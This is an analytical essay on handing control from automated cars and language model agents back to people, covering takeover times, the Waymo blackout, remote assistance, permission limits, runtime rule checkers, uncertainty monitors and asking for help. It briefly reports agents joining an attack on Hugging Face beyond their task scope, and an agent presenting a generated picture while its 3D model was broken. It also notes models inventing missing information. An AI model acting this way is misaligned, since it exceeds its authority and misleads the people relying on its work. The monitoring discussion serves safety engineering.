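Takeover time ends when the driver first acts deliberately, which researchers often define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Drivers take much longer to regain good control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched itself off every six minutes in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. In both, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than a kilometre. Their eyes settled on the road sooner when they could predict the switch-off.

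Under Regulation No. 157, the system switches off once the driver is holding the wheel and overrides it by steering. If the Leeds results carry over to real roads, the car then becomes fully manual at the start of the half-minute when the driver's control is least steady. Automatic emergency braking can cover part of that period, but it won't keep the car in its lane.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested what drivers do with the time left after they take over. In a simulator, 57 participants played a memory game while the car travelled at 100 km/h. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash in its lane, they received a request to take over and had to change lanes to avoid the crash. Each participant did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of game difficulty.

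No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. A harder game also brought them closer to a collision but had no significant effect on their braking or steering. Drivers with five or six seconds left after taking control did best, and those with less than a second left did worst.

The seven-second limit makes this last result difficult to interpret. Having five or six seconds left means that the driver took over within one or two seconds, so the best performers were also the quickest. The experiment can't show whether a slow driver would do equally well with more time. When Liang and colleagues asked drivers how long they would have liked, the answers came close to a straight line:

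preferred time = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who needed two seconds to take over would have preferred nearly eight seconds in total, and one who needed five would have preferred over ten.

They used these answers to derive a rule by which the car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. The rule's average error in matching the drivers' preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds, but none of the drivers drove with it. The total time also drops just above the three-second threshold, so a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 gets only 8.4 even though that driver is slower. Adding 6.35 seconds for everyone would be simpler and would remove this drop.

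No such rule helps when the hazard appears late. The accident scene described earlier comes into view at 150 metres, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second would hit it in five seconds. The car has to respond without handing over, whatever the driver would have preferred.

### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has no driver on board, but it can request help from a remote adviser, who might confirm that the car may proceed or mark a path for it to follow. This works well when a single car encounters something unusual, because the adviser can spend a minute on it.

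On Saturday 20 December 2025, a failure in the utility PG&E's network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across major roads, police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. Waymo's robotaxis stopped and traffic backed up behind them, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Smith noted from images of that day that cars appeared to have stopped in junctions and live lanes and that some robotaxis were blocking others.

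Three days later, Waymo explained what had happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests arrived in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said that it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

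As the blackout went on, Waymo suspended its service, instructed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised better emergency plans, more coordination with the mayor's office and updated training for firefighters and police.

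Waymo's account makes sense, but it leaves out the figures needed to judge the remedy. The company didn't say how many requests the cars made, how long they waited, or how often an adviser told a car not to go. If advisers almost always agreed with the car, the checks were mostly false alarms and Waymo loses little by dropping some, but if they often disagreed, the update removes a useful safeguard.

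Koopman also argued that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could knock out traffic lights, damage roads and overload or disable the mobile network at once. Smith said that if the blackout had taken down every wireless network, the cars could not have received remote help. A federal advisory committee had recommended this kind of emergency planning in late 2024, a year before the blackout.

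Smith also suggested that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation suggests a problem with the queue. A company can lengthen its queue, for example, by answering requests strictly in order when cars are lined up and the third can't move until the first does.

Smith would also classify a car by what it does while it waits. A system that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition is level 4, but one that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3. When a driver in the seat fails to respond, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to start a manoeuvre of its own. A request for remote assistance needs a time limit too, after which the car moves out of the way if it safely can.

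### How one cause can overwhelm the advisers

In this invented example, a company runs 1,000 cars, and an adviser spends two minutes on each request. If each car makes one request an hour, that is 2,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 33 advisers busy on average. During a blackout, each car needs help every ten minutes. That is 12,000 minutes of work an hour, which would keep 200 advisers busy.

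Suppose the company has 50 advisers on duty. On an ordinary day, if cars run into trouble independently of one another, all 50 will be busy for less than 1% of new requests. In the blackout, the advisers can answer only 25 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. In that time, each car drives for eight minutes, is with an adviser for two and waits for 30. At any moment, about 750 cars are stopped in the queue, many of them in the road.

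The company planned for 33 busy advisers and had 50% more than that, but the margin covers only random variation in demand. Fog, floods, closed roads, power cuts or a faulty software update can make many cars need help at once. A monitor with an excellent error rate in single-car tests can still produce such a surge in requests, even if every alarm is correct.

Hiring 150 more advisers to sit idle on most days would be expensive. Waymo's update instead reduces the number of requests per car. One answer could also serve several cars. If an adviser's decision about a junction where the traffic lights are out applied to four cars there, 50 advisers could do the work of 200. Any mistake would also affect all four cars, so sharing answers suits questions about the junction ("are the lights out?") better than questions about one car's path.

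The company's other decisions can also increase the demand for advisers. Half a year after the blackout, Waymo addressed problems in freeway construction zones partly by allowing more remote assistance. That may well be right for a single car at a row of cones, but a night with many closures would again produce many requests at once.

### Driving a car from a distance

A remote driver has a harder job than an adviser, because the car depends on the connection at every moment. If the link fails at 50 km/h and the car takes two seconds to notice, it travels 28 metres with nobody in control. Manufacturers can fit several modems, but they don't control the mobile masts or how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can guarantee the connection well enough to base a safety argument on it.

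Brettin and colleagues argue that it is confused to describe remote driving as a way to extend the operational design domain (ODD), as companies often do. If the roadworks in their example are inside the automated system's ODD, the system should be able to drive through them alone. If the roadworks are outside it, nobody can rely on the system to stop the car safely when the remote link fails.

They would therefore limit remote driving to places where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a separate on-board system built only for that purpose. The international standard ISO 23793-1 instead makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system. Germany's new regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires such a function but does not specify how it should work.

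A simpler method, which other researchers had proposed earlier, is to drive remotely only while the free corridor ahead is long enough to brake in. If the car notices a lost link within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h but 128 metres from 108 km/h. Keeping 13 metres free is realistic in roadworks, but keeping 128 metres free is often impossible in motorway traffic. A free corridor also doesn't protect against the vehicle behind, which made straight-line braking unsafe in the team's earlier simulation.

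The proposal from Brettin and colleagues rules out remote driving in some of the places where a stranded car most needs it. To stop safely among cones and workers, a system must also recognise at least some of them, but stopping is easier than finding a way through, especially at low speed.

### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Most rules and research cover only what happens until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin know of no earlier work on how an automated car should rejoin traffic after stopping. The table lists the rules they compare alongside those of Regulation No. 157.

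| Rule | What has to happen before the car moves off |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A person gives manual input; the system stays off until the next engine start |
| European Commission regulation | The car's self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person always takes part |
| German and Swiss rules | An operator checks the manoeuvre that the car proposes |

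The European Commission's rule seems to let a car resume driving based on its own checks. That is reasonable when a blocked sensor has started working again, but much less so when the car's software misjudged the situation, as the Cruise car's did, because the same software would be checking its own mistake.

Under Regulation No. 157, a car that makes an emergency stop for an obstacle may drive on by itself when the danger has passed. The system handled the obstacle, and nothing suggests that it has left its validated domain. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car has to wait for a person, because either it has failed in some way or the driver didn't respond.

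None of these rules covers what to do if the cause of the stop remains. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies may still drive normally, but a fault in the other would leave it with none. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance on whether such a car may continue for a short distance, or on how to get a defective car off the road. The Commission leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Under Swiss rules, if the system can't move the car itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

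Before moving a stopped car, a remote operator has to find out what is happening inside and around it, possibly by talking to the passengers. The operator then has to establish why the car stopped and whether the cause has gone. If it hasn't, the operator has to establish what the car can still do. The operator must then check a plan for rejoining traffic against the traffic rules and watch the car carry it out. Most of the information comes from the car's own sensors, and a faulty sensor may be the reason it stopped. The operator may have had nothing to do for an hour before the call, and may also be looking after other cars. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes under these conditions.

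The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a better place. On a motorway, a car in a live lane should usually move to the shoulder if it can. Moving is also dangerous, because the connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to steering around a stationary car may not expect it to start moving.

Rejoining fast traffic can be riskier than waiting, even for a fully working car. A car accelerating from rest at 2 metres per second squared takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to reach 30 metres per second. A vehicle behind it at that speed covers 450 metres in the same time, so the car needs either a gap of at least 225 metres behind it or 225 metres of empty shoulder on which to accelerate. If the fog that made it stop still limits its view to 60 metres, it can't check for either.

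The cause must also be unlikely to return soon after the car sets off, which Kröger and Brettin want the operator to judge. For patchy fog, a designer could prevent rapid switching by setting a stricter limit for resuming than for stopping. If the alarm goes off at 200 metres of visibility, for example, resuming could require 300 metres for five minutes. The UN's requirement for a new engine start also prevents rapid switching, but it doesn't depend on whether the weather has improved. Fog lifts for all the cars in a fleet at once, so letting them set off a few at a time would avoid a second surge of requests and a crowd of cars pulling out together.

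If staying and moving are both too dangerous, the operator still has to choose. Kröger and Brettin note that this choice could raise legal problems, and the rules contain no guidance on it. For each kind of fault, manufacturers could at least work out in advance how far and how fast a damaged car may move, so the operator does not have to set limits while traffic approaches.

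## Finding a boundary for language model agents

The rules for stopping and restarting a car depend on its makers having described where it can drive. Nobody has an equally good way to describe what a language model agent can do. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, supplier records and bank account so that it can handle invoices. The engineers can list the currencies and file formats they have tested. But an invoice may be difficult because of a clause in a contract, or a discount that two people agreed by phone, and software can't easily detect either while the agent works.

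### Why an operational design domain is hard to write

A carmaker can check whether its training images include snow, but a company that uses someone else's language model usually can't make the equivalent check, because developers disclose little about their training data. Full disclosure would be of limited help. The data include so much of the public web that nearly every phrase in a request is familiar, even though the request as a whole is nearly always new. Unfamiliarity would also be weak evidence of failure, as it is for image classifiers.

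Agents also receive requests in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. A robotaxi receives a destination, but an agent may be told to "sort out the Hartley account", which could mean paying a supplier's invoices, disputing them or closing the account. These tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent has to choose one before anyone can check whether the task is inside the validated domain.

An agent's average success rate is little help in predicting whether it will succeed at a particular task. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, including floor plans, animations and data analysis. The professionals who did the work took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges count a project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*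 lists automation rates of 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also scored 89.3% on part of a test of operating a computer.

An agent's success can vary even within a project. One RLI client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture it delivered, while its 3D model was malformed.

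A limit on task length, such as four hours of human work, might be a sensible boundary for a coding agent's operational design domain (ODD) but a useless one for a general assistant's. Length is easy to estimate, and longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. If every step succeeds independently with a probability of 99%, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that an agent never repairs its mistakes. In coding, success does fall as the time a human would need rises. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), however, which covers a mixture of work, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with human working time. The kind of task matters more than its length across such a mixture. Models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a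 skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

The boundary also moves with each new model. Fable 5.1 automated 17.9% of RLI projects, less than half its successor's rate, so tests of one version are weak evidence about the next. The model may also change during a task, because Anthropic automatically sends many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models if its safeguards flag them.

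Better models don't necessarily have boundaries that are easier to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the new model close to human experts on most intellectual computer tasks, but still well behind in parts of many of them. These gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and the leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2, in which none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. A manager who knows only an agent's average score can't tell which parts of its work to check.

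### Competence and authority

A car's ODD usually defines both where the car can drive well and where it is allowed to drive. For agents, it helps to separate the two. The invoice agent might be able to pay a £40,000 bill that only the finance director is allowed to approve. It might also be allowed to answer a supplier's tax question but get the answer wrong. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, lists competence across different domains and control over running agents as separate research priorities. For control, it recommends measuring authorisation, containment, reversibility and side effects together with task success.

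Permissions can set an exact limit on an agent's authority. If the bank's software rejects any payment above £500 from the agent's account, the agent can't make one, even if it misreads an invoice or a fraudster talks it into paying. The bank can enforce this limit without estimating how likely the agent is to be right. The limit doesn't show whether the agent is competent to send £480 to the right supplier, but it caps the cost of each mistake. With a further limit of 20 payments a day, the agent can misdirect at most £10,000 a day.

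The limit is this exact only if software outside the model enforces it. An agent may misunderstand or disregard a limit that is only written in its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside the scope of their tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

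Permissions can also combine in ways their designers overlooked. An agent that may read customer files and may send email can send customer files to a stranger, though each permission looks harmless by itself. The company can set a rule for the combination only if someone has thought of it.

### Substitutes for a written domain

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, try to carry the ODD over to agents directly. They define it as a certified set of states of the world. Besides physical conditions, sensing and context, such as the time of day, it covers who has authorised what and which social norms apply. Inside the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" determines how freely the agent may act:

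envelope = (*L*, Π, *H*)

*L* is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* is how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care-home robot plans to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system removes that visit from the plan. The corridor to another is dim but still inside the ODD, so the robot may use it at limited speed.

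This works well for a robot in a building, where somebody can list the rooms and measure the light. For an agent that works only with software, the company has set most of the measurable attributes itself. The table shows four kinds of limit for the invoice agent.

| Limit | Example | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated task types | Invoices in English from existing suppliers | Competence, roughly | Hard cases inside a tested type |
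| Permitted tools and data | Read supplier records; no access to payroll | Authority | Misuse of permitted tools |
| Time and spending | Two hours and £20 of computing per task | Total activity | Harm that takes one cheap step |
| Consequence of actions | Drafts go ahead; payments need approval | The cost of errors | Actions whose consequences depend on context |

A list of evaluated task types is the closest thing to a validated domain, because it rests on tests. Each type needs many tests. If the agent handles 20 test invoices correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 consecutive successes. The company also needs a way to recognise the type of each new request. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests a relevance classifier, which flags requests outside an agent's intended scope, such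 as a question about the height of the Empire State Building. Such a classifier would not flag an unusually complicated invoice, because its topic is within the agent's scope.

Limits on time and money are easy to enforce. The Center for AI Safety gave each RLI agent up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Such limits stop an agent that keeps working without making progress, and OpenAI recommends limits on retries for the same reason. But they do little to limit the harm from a single bad action, because deleting a supplier database may take a second and cost almost nothing.

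One way to set a boundary for a language model agent is to rank its actions by consequence. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The agent then pauses for a check, or for a person, before a high-risk step. Chow's rule gives a reason for this. If a wrong action is 1,000 times as bad as a pause, the agent should act only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right, and showing that takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Engineers will rarely have such evidence for the most serious actions, so restricting the agent's authority is the better choice.

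A fixed rating for each tool is crude, however, because the same command can delete a temporary file or the only copy of a contract. Rating the command as high risk would cause constant interruptions, while rating it as low risk would eventually let the agent delete a contract. The rating has to depend on what the tool is about to act on.

### Rules that check each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing runtime rules for agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. The system can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. In one example, an agent is asked to send $100 to Bob. A rule that triggers before any transfer checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If Bob is the user's son, the money goes through; otherwise, the user has to confirm.

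Wang and colleagues tested this on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Most of the others were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, in line with the paper's figure of "over 90%". Human checkers then let 58 of the flagged programs (17%) run because they were harmless. The share flagged varied widely between categories. The rules flagged all 26 programs that visited risky websites but only three of 25 in a category about leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes to respond.

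These figures show that the language can express many known risks. They are weaker evidence about unknown ones, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules from a tenth of the cases, the rules stopped 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of these rules covered only the sensitive files in the examples and missed similar ones.

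The problem resembles the choice between permissive and restrictive ODDs. AgentSpec is permissive by default, because an action that matches no rule goes ahead, but an individual rule can be restrictive. For a simulated household robot, one rule allowed pouring liquid only onto objects from an approved list, such as houseplants. This rule protected laptops without mentioning them, and it alone prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios. With all the rules active, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe ones fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. An approved list covers hazards the designers didn't think of, as long as they can list what is safe and accept some needless refusals.

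Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the 25 seconds the code agent needed for a task. Rules written by o1 were less reliable for the robot, and one of them banned all pouring. Of the actions these rules stopped, 96% were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

Other systems check the order of actions as well as each action separately. For example, a company might require its agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Bensalem and colleagues report that Agent-C followed such rules perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks, and that ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, recovered 90.1% of them. An agent that follows these rules perfectly could still refund the wrong amount.

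Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can ever be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. One layer can compare a plan with the user's intentions and the company's policy before the agent looks at anything. A second needs to know the current state of the world, and a third has to watch the actions as they happen. If the layers fail with probabilities *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, then:

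probability that all three hold ≥ 1 − (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃)

If each layer has a failure rate of 1%, at least 97% of tasks are safe, even if the failures tend to occur together. The argument about timing is sound, but it doesn't require three separate components, because one component could run at all three stages. Bensalem and colleagues reply that this would recreate their three layers inside that component. Measuring the three failure rates is a harder problem, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a settled way to do it when an agent's steps depend on one another and its working conditions keep changing.

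### Signals of uncertainty in the model's answers

Rules and permissions work without any estimate of whether the agent is right. Engineers who want such an estimate can start with the probability that a language model gives each token, the word or fragment of a word that it writes next. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a combined probability of 13%, so engineers often use the average per token instead. Both figures partly measure how predictable the wording is. For example, a model can give nearly all its probability to one date but split it between "3 March" and "the third of March".

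Semantic entropy, which dates from 2023, removes the effect of wording. The model answers the same question several times, and a second step groups the answers by meaning. If *p*_c is the share of answers in group *c*, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c

Suppose the invoice agent reads a due date from a blurred scan ten times. If six answers mean 3 March, three mean 5 March and one means 3 May, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean 3 March, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. But it is also zero if the blur makes the model read the same wrong date every time, because semantic entropy only detects errors that vary from one sample to the next.

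The same idea works for actions. An agent can draft its next step several times before carrying one out, and a monitor can measure how much the drafts differ, as STAC does with a robot's plans. This multiplies the compute needed for the step by the number of drafts. It also raises false alarms in open-ended work, where two different letters to a supplier may both be good.

Engineers can ask the model how confident it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from earlier studies of this method. Several found that stated confidence performs badly and generalizes poorly to new settings. Others found that extra training improves it, and that with the right prompt larger models state probabilities closer to their actual accuracy.

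Kirichenko and colleagues' own benchmark tests a more basic ability, declining to give a definite answer when none is possible. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some lack a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. They also made new unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and keeping only the final question. A model could pass by saying that it didn't know, asking for the missing detail or pointing out what was wrong with the question.

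The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a medical one. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers. These reasoning models often invented the missing information. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

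Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards definite, confident answers. An instruction describing when not to answer helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention. A company can easily add such an instruction, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves a model's ability to reason about uncertainty.

All these models date from before mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. But ability may still be separate from knowing when to abstain. In 2026, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* described a model that led a general intelligence index but had a 50% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, which was 14 percentage points higher than an earlier Opus model's rate. This fits poorly with Mollick's view that the remaining gaps are no longer about hallucination,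 although he was writing about a newer model.

An unanswerable question is also an easier case than most of an agent's work. For example, an agent checking an invoice against the wrong contract appears to have all the information it needs.

### Signals over many steps

An agent's early mistakes can make its later steps look more certain. For example, it might misread a due date at step 3 and write the wrong date in its notes. When it reads the notes at step 40, every sampled output gives that wrong date with high token probabilities. A monitor that scores only the latest step would find nothing unusual, so a monitor has to keep the scores from early steps or trace each important fact back to its source.

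Checking every step also multiplies false alarms, as it does for cars and robots. Conformal calibration on the highest score in each run fixes this, but it requires finished, graded runs and new tasks that resemble them. An agent that receives open-ended requests may get tasks unlike the graded ones even in normal use.

Some rule systems now evaluate several steps of a task together. Bensalem and colleagues describe Agent Behavioral Contracts, which require a rule to hold with a set probability over a window of steps. These contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed. PRO2GUARD learns from earlier runs how agents move between states, then estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe one. If 30% of past runs that opened a message to an outside address went on to send it, and 20% of those attached customer data, the estimated risk when an agent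 opens such a message is 6%. These estimates depend on the agent's current task resembling the recorded ones.

### Signals from inside the model

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but then gave a definite answer. A monitor could read the reasoning as well as the answer, but doing so also made more responses to answerable questions look like abstentions. The increase was largest for models trained to produce repeated self-questioning.

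*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This is a good reason to try a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to recognise a state such as "this problem has no solution". A probe takes little computation to run and doesn't depend on what the model writes.

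A probe needs labelled examples, however, and may learn features that are specific to them. The robot probe that Mahato and Ren trained did much worse when the failures came from a different kind of image change than in its training examples. If a model misreads a contract and nothing in its activations reflects the mistake, a probe also can't distinguish the answer from an ordinary, confident one.

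### Checking the work itself

A monitor can examine the agent's output instead of the model's uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety found that RLI agents tended to overrate their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic, which improved the results. The critic opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and returned the work for revision until it approved it or the budget ran out.

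A critic is less reliable as the final judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold so that it accepted around 3% of projects from four earlier models, about the same share as human judges had accepted. The Center then used the judge to evaluate work from two newer models.

| Model | Human judges accepted | Automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
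| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The humans had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, even assuming the judge accepted every project that the humans did. The threshold that worked for older models stopped working once the work looked better. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but not for deciding whether to send a particular piece of work to a client. To detect the fake bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and current agents are weakest at operating this kind of professional software.

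The table compares how well each signal holds up in the two cases that matter most at a boundary.

| Signal | Unfamiliar task | Confident error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Weak, since unusual wording also lowers them | Missed |
| Semantic entropy and disagreement | Useful if errors vary between samples | Missed if every sample repeats the error |
| Stated confidence | Unreliable without suitable training | Missed |
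| Probes | Unreliable unless the training examples are similar | Caught only if the activations reflect the problem |
| Review by another model | Needs new calibration | Caught if the reviewer can inspect the evidence |
| Comparison with an independent record | Works if a suitable record exists | Caught |

Only the last signal works well in both columns, because it doesn't depend on any model's judgment. If the invoice agent records a payment of £480, a program can compare the amount with the purchase order and the account number with the one the supplier registered. Similarly, a program can run a coding agent's work against tests that the agent didn't write and can't change. These checks can also be wrong, for example when the purchase order contains the error, but the agent's confidence doesn't make them less reliable.

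Much of what people ask agents to do has no such record. No database holds the right tone for a letter to an angry supplier, or the right reading of an ambiguous contract. For that work, the company has weak signals of whether the agent is competent, but it can control exactly what the agent is allowed to do. It can let the agent write the letter, for example, and withhold permission to send it.

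## When an agent should ask for help

An agent that may write a letter but not send it has to ask someone before the letter goes out. An agent may also need to ask because it can't do the task alone, for example when it can't tell which of two contracts applies to an invoice. Every question takes somebody's time, so an agent that asks about everything saves no work, but one that never asks may eventually make a mistake nobody can undo. Theorists have studied how few questions an agent can ask without running that risk.

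### A model in which risks multiply

Most learning algorithms try things and see what works, which is acceptable only if every mistake is recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption. In their model, the agent meets a situation *x*_t at each step *t* and takes an action *y*_t. The payoff μ_t(*x*_t, *y*_t) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product of the payoffs:

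μ₁(*x*₁, *y*₁) × μ₂(*x*₂, *y*₂) × … × μ_T(*x*_T, *y*_T)

Small risks therefore add up over many steps, as small error rates do.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by querying a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as *T* grows. The usual goal in learning theory is only for the average loss per step to approach zero, which is too weak here because it still allows a growing number of mistakes, and a single one can be fatal.

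The paper's first result is negative. In the worst case, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help approaches zero, its regret approaches one, meaning it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into sections whose correct actions are unrelated, so advice in one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 100 sections and 10,000 steps, and the agent has asked in only 20 sections. It has to guess in the other 80, and gets about 4,000 steps wrong. If each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.25%, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Asking once in every section would solve this example. But if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there is always a case with too many sections for the agent to cover.

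The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, which roughly means that answers about some situations narrow down what the mentor would do in others. Suppose a finance director approves every payment below a fixed limit that the agent doesn't know. If the director approves £300 and rejects £700, the agent can work out the answers for £200 and £900, and asking about £500 halves the remaining range. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both approach zero. It mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and occasionally queries at random to improve that guess. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action.

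### What counts as a similar situation

The algorithm relies on advice carrying over between similar situations, an assumption called local generalization. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, the assumption is:

|μ_t(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ_t(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The left side is the change in risk when the agent uses the mentor's advice for *x*′ in situation *x*. The right side is a constant, *L*, times the distance between the two situations. If *L* is 0.02 and the situations are 0.5 apart, using that advice adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

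Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) defend the assumption with a medical example in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, the two spots would not really be similar, and a good representation would place them far apart.

This reply preserves the assumption but makes the distance much harder to define. Suppose the invoice agent is asked to pay £480 to a supplier's usual account one month and £480 to a new account the next. The requests differ by only a few digits, so a distance that compares wording would put them close together, even though the new account may belong to a fraudster. To put them far apart, the distance would already have to include the knowledge that changed account numbers are dangerous. For a narrow task, designers can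 supply this knowledge by listing features such as the amount, the supplier and whether the account has changed. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that accepts any request, for the same reason that nobody can write its operational design domain (ODD).

The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant earlier situation, not the full representation. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might estimate that distance, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their proof in effect requires a perfect detector. On the hardest image tests, existing detectors miss most unfamiliar inputs.

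### When the agent also has to get work done

An invoice agent could avoid catastrophe by never paying anything, so the 2025 paper also requires the agent to earn rewards, in a world where some actions permanently rule out better outcomes. In its simplest example, one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell them apart without help. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a wrong choice counts against the agent even if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

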